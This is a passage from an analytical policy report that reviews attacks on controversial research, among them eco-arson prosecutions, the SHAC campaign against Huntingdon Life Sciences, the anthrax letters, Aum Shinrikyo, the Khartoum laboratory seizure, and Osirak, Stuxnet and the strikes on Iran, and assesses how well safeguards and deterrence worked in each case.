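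Small cells are hard to find from outside, but every member knows enough to convict the rest. In the terms of the earlier inequality, prosecutors accepted a lower penalty (*L*) for members who talked, to raise the chance of catching the others (*q*). These deals explain some of the uneven prison terms in the table, such as nine years for Ambrose and almost 22 for Mason for the same fire.

### How a terrorism finding lengthened Mason's sentence

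Federal judges in the United States start from guidelines that assign an offence a level, which is then used to set a range of months in prison. Mason's offence began at level 24. Her leadership role added three levels, her multiple convictions added two, and her guilty plea removed three, bringing it to level 26. A finding that the crime was meant to promote terrorism added another 12, raising it to 38.

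Mason had no previous convictions that counted, which put her in the lowest of six criminal history categories, but the same finding moved her to the highest under the terrorism rule. At offense level 38, this change alone raised the suggested sentencing range from 235–293 months to 360–480 months.

The trial judge thought the 12-level increase too blunt because it did not distinguish between more and less serious acts. He used level 32 instead, which gave a range of 210–262 months, and chose the top of it. Prosecutors had promised not to ask for more than 240 months and kept to that figure.

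Mason appealed, arguing that 15 other defendants had caused more financial damage and received no more than 13 years. The appeal judges replied that most of those defendants had cooperated with the authorities and it was unclear whether their judges had applied the terrorism rule. Mason had also admitted causing between $2.5 million and $7 million in damage for the ELF, far more than the Michigan State fire alone caused. Still, the Washington fire did more than five times as much damage as the Michigan State fire, and nobody convicted of it received more than seven years.

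She also argued that longer sentences do not deter other people. The judges held that the law allows a court to consider deterrence when it sets a sentence, but their ruling did not settle whether longer sentences deter people.

### Did the prosecutions stop the fires?

HSToday credits the crackdown after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and especially Operation Backfire, the FBI's investigation of the western fires, with greatly reducing this kind of violence in the United States. The operation led to the conviction of 15 people over a series of 17 arsons, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oakland Woman Sentenced For Role In 2001 Arson* (2012).

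But long prison terms cannot explain why the violence fell, because it fell years before anyone received one. The western fires that Wilson describes ended in 2001, and Rodgers was not in custody until late 2005. The crimes that investigators attributed to Ambrose and Mason ended in 2003, four years before the discovery in the bin. Ambrose's lawyer said that his client had been inactive for a long time.

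Fear of capture is a better explanation, at least for Ambrose and Mason, who knew by 2003 that investigators suspected them. The change in public mood after September 2001 may also have mattered, as may age, exhaustion and private quarrels, which crime figures don't record. Mason argued that her crimes were tied to her relationship with Ambrose, which ended in 2006, though the trial judge found that she had since been in contact with other activists who broke the law.

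The prosecutions did not deter everyone. While Waters's jury was deliberating in 2008, arsonists set what prosecutors called the largest ELF fire in Washington State since the attack on the horticulture centre. Prosecutors later argued that her false claims of innocence had encouraged such crimes by making the case look unjust. They cited the timing as evidence, which is suggestive but does not establish the arsonists' motives.

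The trial also exposed a risk to free expression. An appeal court overturned Waters's first conviction because the trial judge had wrongly let jurors see a folder of anarchist documents. Political literature can help establish a motive, but it can also lead a jury to convict someone for her opinions. Waters later admitted that she had served as the lookout and that her accomplices had built the firebombs at her home. She was therefore guilty, but the judge's error had still given her supporters a real grievance.

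Informants may also lead people who have done nothing illegal to stop attending meetings for fear of being recorded. Ambrose had been well known in lawful environmental campaigning, and Lauren Regan, a civil-liberties lawyer in Oregon, told HeraldNet that activists feared he had recorded their meetings. But his recordings helped to convict Mason after years of conventional detective work had failed to. A reasonable compromise is to use informants against people suspected of particular crimes and keep them away from meetings that are merely radical.

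### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Michigan State had an earlier arson in 1992, over research on mink. The fire caused damage estimated at more than $2.5 million, and the activist Rodney Coronado served more than four years in prison for his role, according to Claims Journal (2008). Animal research is not a dangerous technology as this report uses the term, but its opponents pressured laboratories for much longer than the ELF did and tried methods that others could copy.

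The most ambitious of these campaigns was Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), which began in Britain in 1999 and aimed to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals for other firms. *Learning From A Landmark Animal Rights Campaign*, by the animal-advocacy organisation Faunalytics, notes that the company was already controversial because of documented abuse of beagles and other animals.

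Three masked men with pickaxe handles seriously injured the managing director outside his home, and a court sentenced one of them to three years in prison. An attacker temporarily blinded the marketing director with a chemical spray in front of his three-year-old daughter.

SHAC's main innovation was to target the people and firms that Huntingdon depended on. In March 2000, it wrote to the company's 1,700 private investors in Britain and threatened them with picket lines. Hundreds sold their shares immediately, according to IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001), and one 70-year-old pensioner who kept his found protesters outside his home. Large investors also left, including the fund manager Schroders and the Labour Party, which had held shares through its pension fund, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC)*.

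Protesters next targeted Huntingdon's bank, the Royal Bank of Scotland, which closed the company's account. A letter from the bank's Sir George Mathewson also leaked, and news that the bank lacked confidence in Huntingdon spread to the company's customers and suppliers. The Spectator (2001), in an article sharply critical of the bankers, described the company as close to collapse before Stephens, an American investment firm, rescued it with a loan.

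These firms gave in because they had little reason to stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns £50,000 a year from a laboratory's account and expects protests to cost it £200,000 in guards and lost working time. Dropping the laboratory saves it £150,000. The laboratory may face the same protests, but it would lose all its income by closing. Campaigners can therefore persuade a bank to drop a laboratory that they could never persuade to close, and without a bank the laboratory cannot pay its staff.

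The campaign by SHAC can explain only part of the fall in Huntingdon's market value. Encyclopedia.com reports that the company's value fell from £360 million in 1990 to £5 million in 2001, a drop of almost 99%, but nine of those years came before SHAC existed. Public disgust at the treatment of the animals probably also drove away some investors, who might have sold without any threat. The campaign more plausibly caused the sudden loss of services in 2000 and 2001. In December 2000, the New York Stock Exchange removed the company because its value had fallen below the minimum. In March 2001, the company lost both of its market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell a company's shares) and its place on the London Stock Exchange.

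Huntingdon survived because others replaced the financing and banking services it had lost. Stephens lent it $15 million, and the British government, unusually, gave it an account at the Bank of England, which protesters could not hope to intimidate. Under pressure from SHAC, the company then moved its headquarters to the United States under a new name, Life Sciences Research, but it continued testing on animals.

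By late 2001, the government had also strengthened the Criminal Justice Act so that police could act against intimidating letters and e-mails to staff, investors and banks. SHAC was difficult to legislate against because it combined lawful and unlawful methods. A picket may be lawful on its own, but it is more frightening to an investor who knows that masked men have beaten the company's managing director. Lawmakers had to protect investors and banks from threats as well as beatings, without banning all pickets and so punishing peaceful critics for other people's violence.

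Courts jailed dozens of activists, and SHAC ended its campaign after 15 years. Its leaders blamed government repression, according to The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon*. Their statement is some evidence that enforcement worked, although defeated campaigners have reason to blame the state rather than admit that support had faded. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’*, which summarises a sociological study of the campaign, calls SHAC surprisingly successful at driving away business partners. It also reports that Huntingdon returned to normal after the authorities broke up SHAC. The company later became part of Envigo, which continued to sell animals to researchers.

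## Pathogen laboratories: the anthrax letters and the seizure in Khartoum

Investigators concluded that a scientist had used material from the laboratory where he worked in the American anthrax letters of 2001. In 2023, fighters in Sudan's civil war occupied the national public health laboratory, which contained disease samples. Neither was an attempt to stop research. Because a pathogen laboratory stores dangerous pathogens, a failure of its safeguards, whether caused from inside or outside, can harm people who have never been near it. The ELF's fires, by contrast, mostly harmed the people who worked in the buildings.

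### The letters and the case against Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and media organisations in New York and Florida. Anthrax, a bacterial disease, is most dangerous when people inhale the spores. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Two of the dead worked at a Washington postal centre that stayed closed for more than two years. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution.

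The sender dated the letters 11 September 2001 and wrote them to look like the work of Islamist extremists. Investigators did not know at first whether they were looking for a foreign state, a terrorist organisation or one person. They spent seven years and more than 600,000 working hours on the case. In August 2002 it became widely known that they suspected Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, which works on defences against biological weapons. They later cleared him completely.

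By 2007, genetic tests had led the FBI to a single flask of spores at the same institute. Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax researcher, had created and maintained the spores in it. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. Laboratory records showed that Ivins had been alone in the laboratory late at night in the days before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not explain why. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he killed himself in July 2008, so the case never went to trial.

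Prosecutors alleged that Ivins sent the letters to save his research. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. By the summer of 2001, one vaccine was failing its potency tests, critics were blaming it for illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War, and his managers were considering moving him to work on another disease. Within months of the letters, regulators approved the vaccine even though it did not meet the original potency standard. If the prosecutors were right, Ivins frightened the public to keep a government programme alive, which is almost the reverse of what the arsonists and the Mexican bombers wanted. But they inferred this motive mainly from his e-mails and his statements to investigators. The programme's recovery shows that the attacks helped it, but does not establish that he planned them for that purpose.

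### What the science could not settle

The FBI asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to review the bureau's scientific work. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the Council's committee found genetic similarities consistent with the FBI's account. But the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently in another batch. Problems with the collection of comparison samples from other laboratories also limited the conclusions. The committee took no view on Ivins's guilt and saw no classified material.

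The flask narrowed the list of suspects more than any other evidence did. In the weeks around the attacks, only 14 people had access to the rooms where it was kept. The Justice Department counts up to 377 people with access to the relevant rooms in two buildings since 1997, though it may have counted some of them twice. Investigators also examined two outside laboratories that had received material from Ivins. If the spores came from another batch, ruling out everyone else in these groups would not leave Ivins as the only suspect.

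The remaining evidence is circumstantial. For example, the envelopes resembled those sold at Ivins's local post office, but post offices across Maryland and Virginia had received envelopes from the same batch. The FBI's conclusion is plausible and fits a large amount of evidence, but it was never tested at trial.

### Guarding against people who are allowed in

The paper *Pathogen Security* quotes a definition of security as making it harder for would-be attackers to get dangerous pathogens. Such measures would not have stopped Ivins, whose job required access. Any employer that has to trust its staff with something dangerous, including an AI company, has the same problem.

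After the letters, the US Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which required laboratories to register their most dangerous agents and required the people who handle them to pass a federal background check. Later rules for the highest-risk agents, including anthrax, added assessments of each worker's suitability and a system for reporting worrying behaviour. The US Army has its own programme, biological surety, which *Pathogen Security* describes as keeping the work safe and protecting these agents from theft and misuse.

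Vetting might have raised doubts about Ivins. By his own account, he had twice burgled houses of a sorority he was obsessed with. According to court papers filed in 2008, an earlier psychiatrist had called him homicidal. But a criminal records check finds only what the police know about, and a clinic's notes may never reach an employer. Asking for medical records would close that gap, but scientists who fear losing their laboratory access may then avoid treatment. They would have less reason to hide an illness if it led to a temporary move to other duties, with a clear way back, rather than permanent exclusion.

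Reporting depends on colleagues noticing something and being willing to speak up. A few months after the attacks, Ivins tested his workplace for anthrax without permission, found contamination in his own area and cleaned it up without telling anyone. A strict duty to report contamination would have made his silence an offence. It would also burden honest staff with paperwork after every minor spill, and a duty to report colleagues' behaviour could lead to people being investigated because someone dislikes them. Hatfill's experience is a reason to keep reports about colleagues confidential until someone has checked them.

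Inventories help investigators more than they prevent theft. Ivins recorded one transfer of spores to another laboratory more than three years after making it, which complicated the search for everyone with access. Counting containers is much better at revealing forgotten or unrecorded stocks than at catching a careful insider, because living material reproduces and the removal of a tiny amount may go unnoticed.

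A rule against working alone would have addressed the behaviour that made investigators suspicious. The best comparison is a commercial laboratory that had received some of the same material. Its staff worked side by side during normal hours, and two people were present on each of the only four nights when anyone stayed late. The company kept detailed records because it billed clients for its employees' time, and these helped investigators rule out all 42 people who had entered the room.

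In the earlier inequality, a second person lowers the chance of success and raises the chance of being caught. The rule also takes more staff time, because a late check that took one scientist an hour now takes two. Laboratories could limit the extra work by requiring a second person only for the most dangerous stocks and using cameras for some routine visits. Two people can still conspire, but an insider would have to recruit a colleague, who might report him.

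### Aum Shinrikyo's scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, shows that recruiting scientists does not guarantee success. It began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, when it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. Its biological programme failed. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult's repeated attempts to spread disease or toxins between 1990 and 1993 apparently harmed no one.

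The cult had educated members and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine before starting doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Much of what outsiders know about their work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

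One problem was that a degree in a related science was a poor guide to what a recruit could do. The head of the programme knew about viruses but had little practical experience with bacteria, and much of the skill of working with them comes from practice rather than books. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, contrasting this with chemistry, where a trained person can follow a recipe. The difference may help explain why the organisation killed people with sarin but not with biological agents.

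Management made matters worse. The leader, Shoko Asahara, changed priorities on a whim, and the group quickly lost interest in projects. It also spent time on fantasies such as machines to cause earthquakes, and it moved to large-scale production without evidence that it had anything harmful to produce. An ordinary research group would have stopped to find out what was wrong. But Asahara had ordered the killing of a disillusioned member, so Aum's scientists may have had good reason not to bring him bad news, though Bleek does not say that they withheld any.

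Secrecy also limited the group, whose members avoided legitimate suppliers because they feared that an order could lead the police to them. They apparently tried and failed to steal a sample from a laboratory. A sympathiser then gave them access to a strain used in vaccines. Danzig and colleagues speculate that the source was a contact at the programme head's old university. If they are right, an insider supplied the group, but with a strain that would not have served its purpose.

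Fear of the police also interrupted the work. In 1990, officers arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons programmes, but the cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

The police missed a later chance in 1993, when neighbours of one of the cult's buildings complained about a foul smell. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The complaint probably looked trivial because there were no casualties. Bleek argues that failed attacks can warn of later, more successful ones, and that responding firmly to lesser crimes may prevent greater ones. The cult's murders and sarin attacks support his argument, although Aum is only one group, and a very strange one.

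If the FBI was right about Ivins, one employee with practised skills, suitable equipment and the right material did far more harm with biology than Aum, a rich organisation with thousands of members. Bleek warns that Aum's failure should not be too reassuring, since a later group might be less inept. Protecting laboratories' existing staff and stocks is a more sensible priority than watching every biology student, because there are a vast number of students and few could supply what Aum lacked.

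### The occupation of the Khartoum laboratory

Fighting broke out on 15 April 2023 between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Ten days later, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that fighters had occupied the National Public Health Laboratory in Khartoum. Nima Saeed Abid, the WHO's representative in Sudan, said the fighters had expelled all the technicians and were using the laboratory as a military base, according to Medical Xpress' *'Huge biological risk' after Sudan fighters occupy lab* (2023).

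The laboratory held samples of the organisms that cause polio, measles and cholera. The WHO warned that nobody could manage them properly without the laboratory's technicians or reliable electricity, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, worried that the occupiers could be exposed to dangerous pathogens, according to SABC News' *WHO concern over potential biological risk in Sudan*.

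Abid did not say which side had taken the building. *Fighting Disrupts Critical Laboratory in Khartoum* cites a CNN report in which an unnamed senior medical source blamed the RSF. The RSF told CNN that it had "no control over the laboratory", according to The Western Journal's *WHO Confirms Major Fear About Biolab with Deadly Pathogens in War Zone*. There is no sign that either side wanted the samples. The building's location close to the fighting in central Khartoum may be reason enough to use it as a base.

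Abid's phrase "huge biological risk" made headlines, but the WHO soon gave a calmer assessment. The next day Michael Ryan, the head of its emergencies programme, said that the main biological risks came from the war itself and the loss of health services (Green, 2023, *A public health lab in Sudan has become a battlefield*). On 2 May the WHO rated the risk from the seizure as "moderate". Its spokesman explained that the laboratory could not carry out diagnostic tests because it lacked fuel and trained staff (Polity, 2023, *WHO says risk moderate after laboratory in Sudan seized by fighters*). This explains the harm from losing the laboratory, but not how likely the samples were to escape.

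No release has been publicly confirmed, and no published investigation appears to have ruled one out. In January 2024, Sudan reported a new variant of poliovirus in wastewater from Port Sudan, on the Red Sea coast. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's account of the discovery (2024) does not link it to the polio samples in Khartoum. Such variants develop when the weakened virus in oral vaccine spreads among people with too little immunity, so disrupted vaccination is a more likely explanation than a release from the laboratory.

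Poor records would have made it harder to establish whether any pathogens had been released. A 2016 evaluation led by the WHO found that Sudan had no national inventory of the pathogens in its laboratories, according to an opinion article in BusinessLIVE (2023). The Khartoum laboratory may have kept its own list, but without a copy elsewhere, officials could not easily check what was missing. Uganda has since built a central database of the dangerous pathogens in its laboratories. *Establishment of a National Inventory of Dangerous Pathogens* presents the database as a protection against theft and sabotage, though it would itself need protection because it lists where the samples are.

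Safeguards in the city had been weak long before the war. Elduma (2012), in *Assessment of biosafety precautions in Khartoum state diagnostic laboratories, Sudan*, surveyed 190 laboratories in 2009. Only 32 had appointed a biosafety officer, and only two had a fire alarm. These figures describe ordinary diagnostic laboratories, not specifically the national one. Trained staff with an emergency plan might have had time to secure or destroy the most dangerous samples before leaving, though better alarms would not have kept armed men out.

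The clearest harm was the loss of testing. The Khartoum laboratory went out of service in April 2023, leaving Sudan without its main public health laboratory for about four months of war. In August, the WHO (2023) delivered equipment to turn a laboratory in Port Sudan into a replacement. The Sudan Doctors Network later reported heavy damage to the Khartoum building, according to TRT Afrika.

### Destroying samples before an attack

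The WHO had earlier recommended a more drastic safeguard in Ukraine. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, it told Reuters that it had strongly advised Ukraine's health ministry to destroy high-threat pathogens in public health laboratories to prevent any spills (*WHO says it advised Ukraine to destroy pathogens in health labs*, Malay Mail, 2022). The WHO would not say when it had given this advice, which pathogens it meant or whether Ukraine had followed it.

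Destroying a laboratory's pathogen samples removes the need to keep locks, guards and freezers working to protect them during a war, and leaves nothing for a soldier, thief or insider to release later. This reduces both the gain from an attack (*G*) and the chance of an accident. It does not protect against someone who wants to stop the research, because losing the samples achieves part of that aim. Before destroying rare samples, a laboratory could send duplicates to a secure site abroad, although they could be lost or stolen on the way.

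Staff also have to destroy samples early. In Khartoum, they had at most ten days between the first fighting and the WHO's announcement, and the fighting in the city continued throughout. A plan agreed in peacetime could name the samples to destroy first, the person who may give the order and the event that triggers it.

The WHO's advice to destroy samples also created a political problem in Ukraine. Russia was claiming, without evidence, that Ukraine ran biological weapons laboratories with American support, and the UN's disarmament chief said she knew of no such programme. Annie Lab (2022), a fact-checking project, found that Chinese-language news reports and social media posts had presented the advice as support for the Russian claim, although the WHO gives such advice routinely. Destroying samples in secret can look like destroying evidence, and that accusation would be harder to sustain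 if laboratories recorded what they destroyed and invited the WHO to witness it where fighting allows.

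## Sabotage of inspected nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran

In Khartoum, officials could not easily check what was missing from the laboratory. Inspected nuclear sites usually have much better records, because international inspectors measure the material and examine the equipment. Attackers have bombed such sites in Iraq and Iran, tampered with one through its computers, and killed scientists. Because of the inspectors' figures, these attacks are the best evidence on how long sabotage delays a dangerous technology. People who debate whether states should threaten each other's AI projects treat the attacks as precedents.

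The delay caused by an attack is how much later a programme reaches some goal than it would have otherwise. Nobody can observe when the programme would have reached the goal without the attack, so every estimate is partly a guess. Inspection records reduce the guesswork by showing how fast a plant worked before the attack and how soon it recovered.

### How inspectors account for uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that countries do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. To divert material is to take it out of declared peaceful use, for example to make a bomb. The agency calls its inspections and material accounting "safeguards", though the word can also cover other protections.

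Countries without nuclear weapons accept these checks when they join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's 35-country board, lists Iran's obligations to provide accounts of its nuclear material and design information for its facilities, and to give inspectors access to verify both.

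The accounting works like a stock check in a warehouse. Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should then hold 420 kg. If inspectors measure 415 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 5 kg, which may be stuck in the pipes or may have gone elsewhere.

Between inspectors' visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and they lose it when a gap in oversight lasts too long (Al-Monitor, 2026). After a gap, they can weigh a container again, but they can't see where its contents went in the meantime.

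Most disputes about Iran concern enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Iran's power plant at Bushehr uses Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Centrifuges can produce both, so inspectors need to know how much uranium an enrichment plant has enriched and to what level.

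### The bombing of Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq. French technicians worked at the site and international inspectors visited regularly, according to the Hot Air opinion article *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012). The UN Security Council condemned the strike in Resolution 487 and called it a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system.

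Supporters of the strike argue that it may have kept Iraq from having a nuclear weapon by 1991, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Reiter calls this view the conventional wisdom and disputes it in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. A passage quoted on the politics blog Duck of Minerva makes the stronger claim that the bombing permanently ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions.

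One reason for Reiter's doubts is that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, the other main material for bombs. Hot Air's article, which draws on his work, estimates that Iraq would have needed several years, perhaps until well into the 1990s, to produce enough for one bomb. Iraq would also have had to escape detection, and it had not begun to design a weapon.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources and finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

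Together, these estimates suggest that the strike may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq was close to being able to build one in about 1991, and the reactor, if it had not been struck, might not have yielded enough plutonium for one until later.

This comparison depends on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. If he would have started a secret weapons programme anyway, the strike removed one possible source of material and probably delayed the programme. If the strike persuaded him to start one, as Braut-Hegghammer argues, Israel helped to cause the programme it wanted to prevent. Her Iraqi sources give her account more weight than one based only on the reactor's design, though they cannot show what Saddam would have decided without the strike.

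Even if a strike does delay a nuclear programme, the delay helps only if someone uses the extra time. In a later argument against attacking Iran, Braut-Hegghammer considers three ways to use it: more strikes, containment and regime change. She writes that in Iraq between 1991 and 2003, air strikes achieved little, containment crumbled and regime change was disastrous. Supporters of the 1981 strike can reply that the 1991 war interrupted Iraq's programme before it produced a weapon. But that war followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which the raid's planners could not have counted on.

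The attack also left outsiders able to see much less of Iraq's work. Foreign technicians and inspectors could watch the reactor, but not a programme that Iraq kept secret. This is a form of displacement, and it can also mislead the attacker. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a weapons programme underground and create a false sense of security.

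### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It tampered with the systems that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, so that some of the machines failed. It was a rare example of an integrity attack that broke physical equipment. The United States and Israel are suspected of making it, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013).

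The attack began in June 2009, according to World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War*, and security researchers discovered the worm in 2010. By then it had also infected unrelated computers in India, Germany, the United States and several other countries.

*A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, puts the damage at nearly 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The Iranian government admitted only to problems with a limited number.

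Losing 1,000 machines out of 9,000 would not by itself cause a long delay. If those machines were out of service for six months and the rest worked normally, the plant would lose a ninth of its output over that period, or about three weeks of work. A delay of many months would need other causes, such as long shutdowns to find the fault or engineers who no longer trusted their equipment.

Experts disagree about how much time Iran lost. World Politics Review, relying on a *New York Times* report of January 2011, describes a significant disruption that delayed Iran's nuclear efforts. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who concedes at most a temporary slowdown in the rate of enrichment. Cato adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

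Barzashka goes further than Lindsay in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She analysed IAEA data and concluded that the evidence for Stuxnet's impact was circumstantial, and that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she accepted that the program might have grown faster without the worm, but saw no setback in the period.

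These positions are closer than they sound, because a plant can produce more every year and still produce less than it would have without an attack. Rising output therefore rules out a collapse but not a delay. A modest delay fits the evidence best, since the worm broke a small share of the machines and the stock kept growing. Five-year figures are too coarse to distinguish a loss of three weeks from one of several months.

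Barzashka also argues that the attack may have helped Iran on balance. It revealed weaknesses that might have stayed hidden and made the Iranians more careful, which would make another cyber attack harder. Any attack that damages a target without destroying it could plausibly have this effect. She adds that Iran could progress quietly because the rest of the world believed its programme had suffered a major setback. That is less convincing, since inspectors were still visiting Natanz and recording its growth, so governments that overestimated the damage could have corrected their mistake.

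### The killings of scientists

Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Another attack in November 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the former head of Iran's work on nuclear weapons. Iran blamed Israel for these killings. Israeli strikes killed more scientists during the war of June 2025, as part of an open military campaign.

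The early killings did not stop enrichment. Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew almost tenfold in the five years during which they took place. This is limited evidence about whether killing experts can slow a weapons program, because many technicians can run centrifuges and a plant can replace any one of them. Weapon design may depend much more on a few people's experience, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest is true of biological weapons, but inspectors do not measure progress in design. The effect of the 2025 killings is even harder to isolate, because Israel and the United States bombed the plants in the same two weeks.

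Students may avoid a subject whose leading figures die violently, or they may join the programme out of anger or patriotism. In Mexico, enrolment figures were weak evidence that ITS had not emptied the nanotechnology courses. Similar figures for Iran's nuclear recruits would be hard to trust, because the government has good reason to claim that morale is high and to conceal who works for it.

The killings also give Iran a reason to distrust inspectors, who learn where people work and what they do. Mahmoud-Reza Aghamiri, a nuclear scientist who heads a Tehran university, alleged in November 2026 that foreign powers spy on Iran through the IAEA. He argued that Iran should reconsider its NPT membership if the treaty exposes its nuclear centres and scientists to spying. The hardline newspaper Kayhan published his remarks in *باید پای گروسی را از برنامه هسته‌ای ایران کوتاه کنیم*. The allegation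 is unproven and suits opponents of inspection, but even a government that doubts it will want to hide its staff if it expects them to be assassinated.

### What the bombing did to the work

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. On 28 February 2026 the two countries began a new round of attacks, which also hit some nuclear sites.

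A country can breach its safeguards agreement even while its nuclear sites are under inspection. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its agreement because it had not cooperated fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. Iran has long denied that it wants a bomb.

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants then known to be operating. Iranian officials later said that the country had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

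In October 2026, more than a year later, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

If these statements are right, the bombing had halted enrichment at the known plants for about 16 months by then, a much clearer effect than Stuxnet's. But nobody can tell how quickly Iran would have recovered from the first round, because the second came eight months later. Iran may also have been able to rebuild but left the ruins alone to avoid another strike. And it could have built a smaller plant elsewhere without repairing the bombed ones.

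Bombing a plant prevents future production, but it need not destroy what the plant has already made. The IAEA estimated Iran's stock of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 as follows:

| Form and enrichment level | Amount (kg) |
|---|---|
| Gas form, up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Gas form, up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Gas form, up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Gas form, up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

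The uranium enriched up to 60% is a short technical step from weapons grade. It makes up less than 5% of the total weight, so Iran could move or hide it far more easily than the whole stock. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and estimated the rest partly from the plants' operating records. The Arms Control Association thought this material had probably survived the June strikes.

The length of the delay therefore depends on what happened to those 440.9 kg. If the bombs buried the uranium beyond recovery, Iran would need to rebuild its plants and repeat years of enrichment. If Iran still controls it, a small hidden plant might be enough to finish enriching it. Inspectors could have helped to settle this, but they lost track of the uranium during the same attacks.

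### Losing sight of the uranium

Inspectors had lost some of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program before the bombing. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to places and information. It also stopped giving them early notice of new facilities, and they have not visited its centrifuge workshops since. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and will never be able to restore that record.

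Inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants and measure the uranium until the June 2025 attacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped its work when the bombing began, and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency.

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, which led to a partial return. By November inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had spared, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). Israel National News, citing a later IAEA report, wrote that by February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction at Karun. But Iran did not admit them to the bombed sites, and it cancelled the Cairo agreement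 on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding more information.

The attacks of February 2026 ended the partial return as well, and access since then has been minimal:

| Date | Access for inspectors |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | Agency stops verification in Iran after new attacks |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspection at the Bushehr power plant |
| Following reporting period, to the September report | No access to any nuclear facility |
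| 12–15 September 2026 | Another visit to Bushehr |

The third row comes from *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States published by the UK government. The IAEA's reports record earlier visits after the strikes of June 2025, although JNS describes the September visit as the only one since then.

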